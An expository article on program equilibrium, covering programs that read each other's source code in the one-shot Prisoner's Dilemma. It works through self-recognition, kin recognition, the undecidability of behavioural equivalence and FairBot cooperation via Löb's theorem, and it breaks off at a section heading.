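# Programs that read each other's source code in games, and how limited access to that code can be defined

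## Games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's

In a program game, each player submits a computer program, which receives the full source code of the other player's program and returns an action. In an ordinary game with simultaneous moves, players cannot make their actions depend on what the opponent is about to do. A program that has the opponent's code can sometimes do this, so the players may reach outcomes that they could not reach in the ordinary game.

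Two different interests led to the subject. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), had in mind software agents on the Internet, such as the proxies that bid for their owners in eBay auctions. When several such programs run on one computer, one can read another. Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), started from a difficulty in game theory, which usually assumes that the players know each other to be rational. That assumption is unclear until someone defines "rational", so Howard instead assumed that the players know each other's algorithms.

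### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A program game needs a base game, an ordinary game whose actions the programs choose. The usual one is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Tennenholtz tells a different story, in which two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Opening it counts as cooperating and keeping it closed as defecting. With the first number in each cell for player 1 and the second for player 2, the payoffs are:

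| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Player 1 gets exactly 1 more by defecting in both cases, so defection dominates cooperation, and player 1 can choose it without predicting what player 2 will do. The same holds for player 2. Both therefore defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

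Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Defection is also the cautious choice, since it guarantees at least 0, while cooperation may bring −1. Howard lists all three arguments for defection and considers dominance the strongest.

### Program games and program equilibrium

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a compact definition of the program game. Player 1 chooses a program p₁ from a set of permitted programs, and player 2 chooses p₂ likewise. Write p₁(p₂) for the action that p₁ returns when its input is the text of p₂. The outcome is then the pair of actions p₁(p₂) and p₂(p₁), and player i receives

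uᵢ(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where uᵢ is that player's payoff in the table above. The players do not see each other's programs before they submit their own; only the programs do. Nor does either program move first, for Tennenholtz treats the two actions as taking place in parallel. A program may also return a probability of cooperating instead of a definite action, in which case the payoffs are expected values.

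A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. The pair (p₁, p₂) is one if, for every program q that player 1 could have submitted instead,

u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)) ≥ u₁(q(p₂), p₂(q)),

and if the same condition holds for player 2. On the right-hand side q occurs twice. A player who submits a different program changes the action on his own side, and also changes the input of the opponent's program, which may then return a different action. The dominance argument held the opponent's action fixed while the player switched from cooperating to defecting. Here nothing holds it fixed.

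For example, let p₂ be the crude program "cooperate if the opponent's text has at most 50 symbols, otherwise defect". A short program that always cooperates earns 2 against it, and a short program that always defects earns 3. The defecting program earns 0 if its programmer adds a comment that takes it past 50 symbols, even though the computer ignores comments when it runs the program.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when the programs can read each other. If p₂(q) is defection for every program q, player 1 can earn only 0, by defecting, or −1, by cooperating. But exchanging code also allows other equilibria, including mutual cooperation, as Tennenholtz proved with a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

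### Why the players submit programs and not strategies

Wärneryd (2009) shows in *Observable Strategies* that if players observe each other's strategies directly, without using programs, the game cannot contain every possible strategy.

Wärneryd's example comes from the philosopher David Gauthier, who imagined people choosing between two publicly visible dispositions. A constrained maximiser cooperates only with other constrained maximisers, and a straightforward maximiser always defects. If both players adopt the first disposition, they cooperate, and neither gains by changing. But there are four ways to respond to two dispositions, since a player could also cooperate with both, or with the straightforward maximiser alone. Once these two responses are added to the list of dispositions, Gauthier's original pair is incomplete, because neither specifies what to do against the additions. Four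 dispositions allow sixteen responses, and however many are added, the list never includes every possible response to the dispositions on it.

The general proof is a diagonal argument like the one Georg Cantor used for infinite sets. Suppose that S contains every strategy, and that each strategy in S assigns an action to every member of S. Define a new strategy s′ that, against any s in S, takes an action that s does not take against itself. Then s′ differs from each s in S in its response to s, so s′ is not in S, which contradicts the assumption that S contains every strategy.

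A program game avoids the contradiction by admitting only responses that someone can write in an agreed programming language. The set of permitted texts is fixed before anyone asks what one text does when it receives another. In a language rich enough to run other programs, a programmer can write s′ as "run the opponent's program on its own text and return the opposite action". When this program receives its own text, it runs a copy of itself, which runs another copy, and so on forever. It therefore never returns an action, which avoids the contradiction of returning the opposite of what it returns.

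### Programs that do not halt

A program halts if it finishes and returns an answer. The Prisoner's Dilemma payoff table has no row for a player whose program never halts, so the rules of the program game must cover that case.

Howard describes a seemingly natural way to play, in which a program simulates the opponent's program, with its own text as the input, and chooses the best reply to the result. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Howard therefore requires an answer within a fixed time or number of steps. He also considers a weaker rule, which requires only that a program always stop eventually.

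Tennenholtz restricts the language to programs without loops, so each program runs through its lines and reaches an instruction to act. If a program breaks the rules of the language or does not always fix an action, its author receives less than any payoff in the base game, and every other player receives more than any payoff in it. With the payoffs used here, the author would receive less than −1 and the opponent more than 3. Oesterheld allows either limiting players to programs that always halt or treating a program that never halts as if it had returned some fixed action, such as defection.

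These conventions can lead to different results. If two programs each run the other and copy its action, neither halts. Both players then get 0 if the default is defection, or 2 if it is cooperation. In the second case, an endless loop would be another way to cooperate. Under a time limit, speed matters. Howard imagines "superior" programs on fast computers that can always finish simulating "inferior" ones on slow computers, while the reverse is impossible.

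If all programs in a language halt, and the language lets a programmer pass on a text and reverse an answer, then no program in the language can correctly run every program in it. Otherwise s′ would belong to the language and would have to halt.

### A program as instructions and as text

In the formula p₁(p₂), the computer runs p₁ with p₂ as its input. In p₂(p₁) the roles are reversed. Each program therefore serves as both instructions and data. Tennenholtz traces this double role to John von Neumann's "first draft" of the 1940s, an early description of a computer that keeps its instructions in the same memory as its numbers. Because a program is also a file, the same program or another one can read it and compare it with other files. Programmers now take this for granted, but its use in a one-shot game was new enough to be the basis of an article by Tennenholtz.

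A program often needs its own text as well as the opponent's, either to compare the two or to work out p₂(p₁), where its own text p₁ is the opponent's input. The simplest solution is for the rules to supply it. Tennenholtz's language has an expression, MY PROGRAM, that stands for the text of the program containing it, and Oesterheld also assumes that a program has direct access to its own text.

The rules need not give a program its own source code, because a program can rebuild that text itself. It can do this by storing the text of half of itself and using it twice, once to reproduce that half and once to reproduce the half that holds the stored text. It cannot store a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to be as long as the whole program while being only part of it. Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text this way a quine.

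Howard first shows the trick in plain English, with a paragraph of instructions followed by the same paragraph in quotation marks. Anyone who has the quoted half can reconstruct the whole by writing that half out once without quotation marks and once with them. Howard's version in the programming language BASIC has 37 lines. The first 18 are instructions, the next 18 repeat them as stored data, each with the word DATA in front, and the last is END. To check whether another program is identical to itself, the program goes through the stored lines twice. It first compares them with the other program's instructions, then puts DATA in front of each and compares them with the other program's data.

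The general result behind such constructions is Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem. For any program t with two inputs, there is a program r with one input such that r(x) gives the same result as t(r, x) for every x. In other words, if a program could do something when given its own text, some other program can do it without being given its text. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, stresses that a machine can refer to itself in this way while it performs other tasks. In the program game, access to one's own code is therefore convenient but gives no extra power, provided the language is rich enough for the theorem to apply.

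### Code and behaviour

Two programs can have different code but the same behaviour, meaning that they return the same action on every possible input. For example, one program could be "if the number of symbols in the opponent's text is even, cooperate; otherwise defect", and another could be "if the number of symbols in the opponent's text is odd, defect; otherwise cooperate". Both cooperate when the number is even and defect when it is odd.

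A program's code determines its behaviour, but programs with different code can behave identically, because a programmer can always add a comment or a space without changing what the program does. Howard points out that adding a few spaces to a self-recognising program produces a new type, which cooperates with its own copies and defects against the original. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, seeks a program that avoids this weakness by disregarding coding style and comments.

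The difference can lower a player's payoff. Suppose the opponent's program has an even number of symbols, so both of the programs above cooperate with it, but it cooperates with the first and defects against the second. If a player replaces the first program with the second, his own program still acts the same way, but his payoff falls from 2 to −1.

In any one game, player 1's payoff depends only on player 1's own action and on p₂(p₁), the action the opponent's program p₂ takes when it reads player 1's program p₁. How p₂ responds to other programs matters only when player 1 considers submitting one of them.

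### From McAfee to Tennenholtz

Programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma before they were able to read each other's code. In the tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported in 1980, programs played many rounds and could use an opponent's earlier moves but not its code. One entry, by J. Graaskamp, tried to detect whether it was playing a copy of itself from its opponent's first 56 moves.

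Howard credits the economist Ken Binmore with the idea of having programs respond to each other's code rather than to each other's moves. Binmore suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads, where a Gödel number is a single number that encodes the full text of a player's program. Preston McAfee had already described a self-recognising program and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions* (1984). Howard reached the same result independently and learned of McAfee's paper only when the 1988 article was about to go to print.

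Ariel Rubinstein took up the construction in his 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, and Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in a 2004 article. Both went beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma and, according to Oesterheld, characterised the payoffs possible in equilibria of program games.

### What limited access can restrict

In all of this work, each program receives the opponent's complete source code. Even so, Howard remarks that players who know each other's algorithms cannot necessarily predict each other's moves. A limit on access can therefore apply either to the code a program receives or to what the program can work out from it.

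One way to limit a program's access to its opponent's code is to restrict its reasoning. The program receives the whole text but may compute for only a limited number of steps, or search only for proofs about the opponent up to a certain length. Another way is to restrict the program's memory. For example, a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, reads the text once, symbol by symbol, and retains only its current state.

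The information itself can also be limited, so that a program never receives the opponent's source code. It may instead be able to run the opponent's program on inputs of its choice, or it may receive only a signal about that program. Wärneryd uses a signal that tells each player only which of a few classes the opponent's strategy belongs to. With two classes and two actions there are exactly four strategies, so the list of dispositions is not endless, and players may respond to what they observe in any way.

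When a program can read its opponent's full source code but has limited ability to analyze it, every difference between two possible opponents is still in the text, where a more capable program could find it. If the program instead receives only a signal about the code, two opponents that act differently can produce the same signal. A player can then replace one with the other without changing what the opposing program receives.

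## Recognising a program by its text, and why behaviour is harder to recognise

A program can compare its opponent's text with its own without working out what either text does when a computer runs it. The comparison goes symbol by symbol and always ends, so two programs that only compare texts avoid the endless regress of two programs that simulate each other. Tennenholtz obtains mutual cooperation from this operation alone. His program, E for short, is:

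*If the opponent's text equals my text, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

### Why no deviation from the equality program pays

Suppose that player 2 submits E. If player 1 also submits E, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If player 1 submits any other text q, E defects against it, and player 1's payoff depends only on what q does:

- If q defects, player 1 gets 0.
- If q cooperates, player 1 gets −1.
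- If q cooperates with probability x, player 1 gets −x on average.
- If q breaks the rules of the language, player 1 gets less than −1 under Tennenholtz's convention.

The best of these is 0, so every deviation lowers player 1's payoff by at least 2. The same holds for player 2, so (E, E) is a program equilibrium. This is true however sophisticated q is, because E defects against every text except its own, even one that contains a complete analysis of E.

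E is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only with a copy of itself, which cooperates in return. When E plays a program that always defects, both players get 0. When it plays one that always cooperates, E defects and gets 3, and its opponent gets −1.

Howard calls this strategy MIRROR. He compares it with unconditional defection in an imaginary tournament with five copies of each, in which every program plays every other program once. With the payoffs used here, a MIRROR program earns 2 from each of the other four MIRROR programs and nothing from the five defectors, for a total of 8, while each defector earns 0. Howard's payoff table gives 1 for mutual defection, so his totals are 13 and 9.

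Howard's BASIC program compares the opponent's program with its own line by line. It prints "Different Program" at the first mismatch, or "Same Program" if there is none. A programmer only has to replace these two messages with defection and cooperation to make it play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Howard argues that two players with the same program are still separate individuals, as twins are, so the game between them is a proper Prisoner's Dilemma. He also distinguishes his case from cooperation between relatives, who share an interest in the total payoff. If both players cared about the total, each would value mutual cooperation at 4, cooperation by only one player at 2 and mutual defection at 0. Cooperation would then be the dominant choice, so there would be no dilemma. In the program game, each player cares only about his own payoff and submits E because any other text would earn him less.

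### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

A folk theorem describes the payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium when they can punish each other. The best-known folk theorems concern games repeated indefinitely, in which a player who defects in one round is punished in later rounds. Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for games played only once. A program in these games reads the other players' programs before it acts, so it can punish a deviation in their text in the same round.

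The theorem uses the minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who replies to them as well as possible. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. Player i's minimax value vᵢ is then

vᵢ = min over the others' mixed strategies of (max over player i's actions of uᵢ).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minmax value vᵢ is 0 for both players, because defection is the worst the opponent can do and the best reply to it earns 0. A payoff is feasible if some choice of mixed strategies produces it, and individually rational if it gives each player at least vᵢ. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones.

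To sustain a given payoff, all players submit the same text. The text lists each player's agreed mixed strategy and, for every player i, the strategies the others use to hold i's payoff down to vᵢ. When the program runs, it looks up the number of the player who submitted it, so the same text works for every player. It then compares its own text with each of the other programs in turn. If player i's text differs, the program plays its player's strategy for punishing i and stops. If all the texts match, it plays its player's agreed strategy.

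Suppose that only player i deviates. Every other program detects the mismatch and plays its part in punishing i, who then gets at most vᵢ. He gains nothing, because the agreement gave him at least vᵢ. His program can read the punishing programs and find the probabilities with which they choose their actions, but this does not help him, because vᵢ is already his payoff from the best reply to those probabilities. His program cannot see the outcome of the random draw before it acts, since all the programs act simultaneously.

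It remains to show that no equilibrium gives a player less than vᵢ. With two players, this follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that each player has a mixed strategy that earns at least vᵢ on average, whatever the opponent does. A player who expects less can submit a program that ignores the opponent's text and plays this strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that program always defects. Tennenholtz states his theorem for any number of players, but this argument does not extend to three or more who randomise independently, because the amount a player can guarantee himself may then be smaller than vᵢ.

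The theorem admits many equilibria besides mutual cooperation. Let player 1 cooperate with probability x and player 2 with probability y. With the payoffs used here, the expected payoffs are

u₁ = 3y − x and u₂ = 3x − y.

The programs can agree on any x and y that give neither player a negative expected payoff. For example, player 1 may always cooperate while player 2 cooperates half the time, which gives them 0.5 and 2.5. Player 1 would prefer a fairer agreement, but if player 2's program contains this one, player 1 gets at most 0 by submitting a program with any other text. The theorem excludes the outcome in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 always defects, because player 1 would get −1.

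Tennenholtz notes that the programs randomise separately, which limits what they can agree to. Suppose two friends want to eat together, and their payoffs are 2 and 1 at one restaurant, 1 and 2 at the other, and nothing if they go to different places. Choosing by a shared coin toss would give each friend 1.5 on average. Programs that toss separate coins sometimes send the friends to different restaurants, so the friends cannot both average 1.5.

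### One changed space

All these equilibria require the players to submit exactly the same text. If two players have different agreements in mind, or word the same agreement differently, their programs punish each other.

If a programmer adds one space to a copy of E, the resulting program, E′, no longer has the same text as E. When the two meet, each compares the other's text with its own, detects the difference and defects. Each player gets 0 instead of 2, although both intended to cooperate. If ten such variants are equally common in a large population, a program meets an exact copy of itself one time in ten and earns 0.2 on average.

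Writing the same program in a different language prevents a match, just as adding a space does. If the rules allow both BASIC and Python, a faithful Python translation of E compares the opponent's text with its own, finds a mismatch and defects against the BASIC original. A player who only formatted his program differently therefore faces the same threat of defection that makes exploitation unprofitable.

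Howard suggests comparing less of the text. A program could look for the subroutine that its opponent uses to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperate if this subroutine is identical to its own, however much the rest of the two programs differ. But the opponent might contain the right subroutine and never call it, or might call it and reverse its answer. The comparison is safe only if the subroutine determines the opponent's action, which is a fact about the opponent's behaviour.

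Howard mentions a similar problem in biology, the "green-beard effect". A gene might produce a visible label, such as a green beard, and also make its carriers altruistic towards anyone with the label. A mutant that has the beard without the altruism can exploit the altruists. Recognising a program by its whole text avoids this weakness, because the label is then the program itself.

### Recognising equal behaviour

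A natural repair is to compare behaviour instead of text. Suppose a program S cooperates with exactly those programs that behave like S on every input. S would be safe from exploitation, because every program it cooperates with also cooperates with it. If q behaves like S on every input, then q(S) = S(S), and S(S) is cooperation because S behaves like itself.

Equal behaviour is not the same as similar design, however. E and E′ differ by one space and follow the same idea, but they behave differently, because E cooperates only with the text E, and E′ only with the text E′. The following program, Z, does behave like E on every input:

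*If the opponent's text equals "…", cooperate; otherwise defect.*

The quotation marks here contain the complete text of E. Z cooperates with E and defects against everything else, including copies of itself. E defects against Z because Z's text differs from its own, so Z's author gets −1 and E's author gets 3. In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, Nakayama calls a program like Z altruistic towards E and finds it remarkable that every self-recognising program has such a counterpart.

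E exploits Z because it compares only texts. A program that could recognise equal behaviour would not make this mistake, but in a sufficiently rich programming language nobody can write one.

### Why equal behaviour is undecidable

A question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every case. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program M eventually stops when run on a given input w. Suppose a program H could always answer this. A programmer could then write a program G that applies H to G's own text, runs forever if the answer is "halts", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so H cannot exist.

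A test of equal behaviour would solve the halting problem. Let p be any program that always halts and returns an action, and suppose that a test T can tell whether an arbitrary program behaves like p on every input. Given M and w, write a program B that does the following with an opponent's text y:

1. Count the symbols in y, and call the number n.
2. Run M on w for n steps.
3. If M has not stopped by then, return p(y).
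4. If M has stopped, return the opposite of p(y).

B always halts, since it runs M for only n steps. If M never stops on w, B returns the same action as p for every y. If M stops after t steps, B and p differ on every text with at least t symbols. T would therefore report that B behaves like p exactly when M runs forever on w. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so T does not exist.

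The proof also shows why testing B on examples is not enough. If M stops after ten million steps, B agrees with p on every text of fewer than ten million symbols. Admitting only programs that halt does not help either, because both B and p halt.

To avoid exploitation, a player may need to know only what the opponent's program does on one input, the player's own program. Even this is undecidable where the language contains programs that never halt, because the program "run M on w, then cooperate" cooperates with a given opponent if and only if M halts on w. If every permitted program halts, the player can find the answer by running the opponent's program on that input, though a program in the same language may be unable to do this for every opponent.

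Nakayama derives the undecidability of equal behaviour from Rice's theorem. If some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no program can determine from an arbitrary program's text whether the function it computes has the property. It follows that a program cannot even decide whether its opponent is a player of the Prisoner's Dilemma, that is, a program that always returns either cooperation or defection. Nakayama concludes that the game needs an outside umpire to admit only genuine players.

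These results apply to languages in which programs can perform arbitrary computations. Tennenholtz's loop-free language is much weaker. In a two-player game, its programs can test only whether the two players' texts are equal, so a person can compare the behaviour of two programs by checking the equal and unequal cases. But the language has no instruction that lets a program check its opponent this way. A fixed limit on computing time also makes equal behaviour decidable in principle, since a program can then read only a limited number of symbols and there are finitely many cases to try. The number of cases, however, grows exponentially with the number of symbols.

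Levine and Szentes (2006), in *Can A Turing Player Identify Itself?*, prove that no procedure can decide whether two Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) are functionally equivalent, and explain why this matters for the theory of repeated play and of evolution. In a repeated game, a strategy responds to the history of earlier moves, so two machines are equivalent only if they respond alike to every possible history, including those that never occur when they play each other.

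Some strategies in evolutionary models do well by cooperating with their own kind, so the model has to specify how a strategy recognises its kind. Levine and Szentes cite Robson's paper on the "secret handshake", a signal by which mutants recognise one another and cooperate. A signal is easy to check, but a program can send it and then defect. Requiring functional equivalence, meaning the same output for every input, would rule out this deception, but no algorithm can check equivalence in general.

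### Recognising related programs

Undecidability rules out a test that gives the right answer about every opponent. A program can still use a test that accepts only some of the programs that behave as it does, and defect whenever the test fails. Nakayama constructs one that accepts an infinite family of related texts. (A program can also search for a proof that a differently written opponent cooperates.)

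A few filler instructions that have no effect, such as "add zero to this number", can be added to the end of any program e, in any number and order, to produce other programs that behave like e. With two kinds of filler, n additions give 2ⁿ different texts, so ten additions give 1,024. Nakayama calls two programs kin if they descend from a common ancestor through such additions.

Kinship is decidable, because a program can remove the filler from the end of both texts and compare what remains. In Nakayama's formal version, programs have code numbers, and an ancestor's number is never larger than its descendant's. A search for a common ancestor of x and y can therefore stop at the smaller of their code numbers.

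The kin-recognition program cooperates if the opponent is its kin and defects otherwise. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that such a program exists, even though its definition refers to its own text. Suppose h(x, y) is cooperation if x and y are kin and defection otherwise. A program can compute h because kinship is decidable, so the theorem provides a program x such that x(y) = h(x, y) for every y. Nakayama's later paper, *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the same proof for any decidable relation. If the relation is equality of texts, the result is Howard's self-recognising program.

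If x is a kin-recognition program, so are all its kin. Suppose y is x with some filler added. Then y returns the same actions as x, so it cooperates with exactly the programs that are kin to x, which are also the kin of y. Any two of these programs therefore cooperate, and their authors get 2 each. Two copies of E, by contrast, would defect against each other if a single instruction were added to one of them.

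Outside the family, the kin-recognition program fails in much the same way as E. If a programmer renames a variable, puts a comment in the middle of the text or translates the program into another language, the original does not recognise the result as a member of the family. One could widen the family to allow renaming and comments, as long as membership remained decidable and all members still behaved alike. But no such family can include every program with the same behaviour, because the set of all those programs is undecidable.

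For this reason, Nakayama can prove that there is always a program z outside the family that behaves exactly like x. This program, the counterpart of Z, cooperates with every member of the family, but each member defects against it, so z's author gets −1 and the member's author gets 3. Nakayama attributes this altruism to bounded rationality, since a family that included every program with the same behaviour would leave no z outside it.

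Kin-recognition programs from different families also do not cooperate with each other. Rice's theorem also rules out a program that cooperates with every kin-recognition program of any family. Nakayama adds that recognising them is harder than the halting problem. If a program halts, running it until it stops confirms this. But no procedure can confirm in every case that a program recognises its kin, and none can confirm in every case that it does not.

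The family nevertheless does well in an evolving population. Its members earn 2 from one another, while an outsider gets at most 0 against any of them, so a small group of invaders cannot spread. The altruistic program z gets −1 against the family and 0 against copies of itself, and Nakayama shows that it is not evolutionarily stable. He compares the family's success to the prevalence of cooperation among relatives and z's failure to the rarity of one-sided sacrifice, but the model represents relatedness only as shared program text.

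### Strategies as decision trees

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach*, restrict the language instead of the family of opponents. They start from the problem that comparing text is too strict and comparing behaviour is undecidable. Their strategies are finite decision trees whose branches carry conditions on what the players do. A computer can verify these conditions by model checking, which tests whether a logical formula is true of a system, typically one with finitely many states.

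In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a tree has two branches from its starting point, one leading to cooperation and the other to defection. The player attaches a condition to the first branch, and its negation applies to the second. The condition may be "always", "never", "the opponent cooperates" or any combination of statements about the players' actions. In longer games, it may also refer to earlier or later rounds. Tit-for-tat, for example, has the condition "this is the first round, or the opponent cooperated in the previous round".

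Since each player's condition may refer to the other's action, the trees cannot always run one after the other. Van der Hoek and colleagues instead ask which outcomes are coherent. An outcome is coherent if the condition on the branch leading to each of its actions is true in that outcome. The number of coherent outcomes depends on the pair of conditions, as in the following cases (C stands for cooperation, D for defection, and player 1's action is listed first).

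| Player 1 cooperates exactly when | Player 2 cooperates exactly when | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| always | player 1 cooperates | (C, C) |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 cooperates | (C, C) and (D, D) |
| player 2 cooperates | player 1 defects | none |
| player 1 cooperates | player 2 cooperates | all four |

In the second row, (C, D) is not coherent because player 1 cooperates even though the condition for cooperating is false. In the third row, every outcome violates one of the two conditions.

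Unlike text comparison, this approach does not depend on wording. A player can replace "the opponent cooperates" with "it is not the case that the opponent does not cooperate", and the coherent outcomes stay the same. The strategy "cooperate exactly when the opponent cooperates" is also safe, because its author never cooperates with a defector in a coherent outcome. It is more generous than E, since it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and earns 2, whereas E would defect and earn 3.

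But two players who both use this strategy may end up at either (C, C) or (D, D), and coherence favours neither because it does not depend on payoffs. Defining a program equilibrium therefore also requires a rule that selects an outcome when several are coherent, and a rule that assigns payoffs when none is. If the first rule selects (C, C) here, neither player can gain by deviating to a strategy that leaves some coherent outcome, because the opponent's condition allows only (C, C) and (D, D), which give payoffs of 2 and 0.

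Van der Hoek and colleagues show that model checking can verify a proposed outcome in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They also prove that deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check, and that no one knows an efficient method for all cases. In the proof, they translate a logical formula into a game with one player for each variable and an additional player whose conditions can hold only if the formula is true. A coherent outcome then corresponds to a way of making the formula true.

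Exactly one outcome is coherent if the players' decisions do not depend on each other in a circle. No circle arises when every condition refers only to past moves, as in tit-for-tat. The one-shot strategy "cooperate exactly when the opponent cooperates" creates one when both players use it.

The restriction excludes infinite games, because finite trees can represent only finite ones, although Van der Hoek and colleagues sketch an extension to infinite games. More importantly for program games, the conditions refer only to the actions in the actual outcome, so a strategy cannot depend on the opponent's text or on what the opponent would have done against someone else. For example, a strategy cannot express "cooperate if the opponent would defect against an unconditional cooperator", which a program in an ordinary language could try to check from the opponent's code.

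## Cooperating when there is a proof that the opponent cooperates

No procedure can tell for every program whether it will cooperate with a given opponent, but in many cases a proof exists, and a program can search for it. FairBot is a program that acts on such a proof:

*If PA proves that the opponent cooperates with me, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

PA stands for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms and rules for reasoning about the natural numbers. PA can express statements about programs because every text has a Gödel number, and running a program is equivalent to a calculation with such numbers. "Me" stands for FairBot's own text, which FairBot can reconstruct as a quine does.

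FairBot is an idealisation, because its search has no limit. A program can list all the proofs in PA and check each one mechanically. If one of them proves that the opponent cooperates, the program eventually finds it. Otherwise it searches forever and never reaches the instruction to defect. Oesterheld points out that provability is undecidable, so FairBot is not a computer program in the usual sense. However, if the rules treat an endless run as defection, the program that lists proofs does behave like FairBot. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues therefore imagine players that can consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that always correctly answers whether PA proves a statement. A real program can stop at a fixed proof length instead, but the theorem used below then needs a length-limited version.

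### The puzzles that led to FairBot

The idea goes back to two puzzles on the forum LessWrong in 2010. *AI cooperation in practice*, written under the pseudonym Cousin it, first describes a program that searches all proofs up to some enormous length for a proof that the program itself returns 1. The program returns 1 if it finds such a proof and 0 otherwise. In the harder puzzle, two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that both take the same action.

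Cousin it argued that the first program returns 1 and the two players cooperate, although one might expect it to return 0 because nothing seems to get the search started. The argument adapts the proof of Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Cousin it had been studying the subject for only four days and warned that the proof was probably wrong or incomplete.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues published the simpler rule as FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). They credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof that two FairBots cooperate.

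### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem concerns sentences of the form □P, read "box P", which mean that P has a proof in PA. Since □P is itself a statement about numbers, PA may or may not prove it. The proof of the theorem relies on three facts about the box, called the derivability conditions. The arrow → means "if … then".

- **Necessitation:** if PA proves P, then PA proves □P. A proof is a finite text, so a calculation within PA can confirm that it is correct.
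- **Distribution:** PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). Given a proof of P → Q and a proof of P, one can join them and add a single step to obtain a proof of Q.
- **Internal necessitation:** PA proves □P → □□P. The calculation behind necessitation follows a general recipe, and PA proves that the recipe works.

None of these conditions says that PA proves □P → P, "if P has a proof, then P is true". This may seem too obvious to need a proof, but Löb's theorem implies that PA proves it only for those sentences P that PA proves anyway:

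*If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.*

The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if PA proves this sentence, then P". Such a sentence exists by the diagonal lemma, which lets sentences refer to themselves, much as Kleene's recursion theorem lets programs refer to their own source code. Bailitis, in *Bailitis first memo*, counts the existence of such sentences as a further condition and notes that Löb's theorem then follows regardless of the details of how the box is defined.

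Suppose, then, that PA proves □P → P. PA also proves each of the following lines:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | choice of L |
| 2 | L → (□L → P) | one half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → P)) | necessitation, line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → P) | distribution, line 3 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □P) | distribution, line 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | internal necessitation |
| 7 | □L → □P | lines 5 and 6 |
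| 8 | □L → P | line 7 and the assumption □P → P |
| 9 | L | lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □L | necessitation, line 9 |
| 11 | P | lines 8 and 10 |

Line 7 holds for any sentence P, true or false. The proof uses the assumption only at line 8, to replace "P has a proof" with "P". Line 8 is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. Line 10 states that L has a proof, which is the condition line 8 requires for P.

### Two FairBots written differently

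Suppose that two players write FairBot independently, one in BASIC and the other in Python. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". FairBot₁ cooperates exactly when PA proves B, and FairBot₂ exactly when PA proves A. Both facts follow from the code, so PA proves

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

Barasz and colleagues derive mutual cooperation by applying Löb's theorem to the combined sentence "A and B":

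1. PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B), since a proof of "A and B" also yields a proof of each part.
2. PA proves (□A and □B) → (B and A), from the two equivalences above.
3. PA therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

So PA contains a proof of B, which FairBot₁ finds, and a proof of A, which FairBot₂ finds. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2.

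The derivation does not compare the two texts. If one player adds a space or a comment, or renames every variable, PA still proves the two equivalences, and the rest follows as before. However, the self-recognising program E defects against FairBot because their texts differ. PA therefore has no proof that E cooperates, so FairBot also defects and both players get 0.

If the two FairBots are identical, A and B are the same sentence, and the equivalences reduce to A ↔ □A. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post on using provability logic in program games, identifies A as a Henkin sentence, one that asserts its own provability. Leon Henkin had asked whether such sentences are provable, and Löb proved his theorem to answer this question. Kurt Gödel's better-known sentence asserts that it is *not* provable, and PA does not prove it if PA is consistent.

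### Why the circle does no harm

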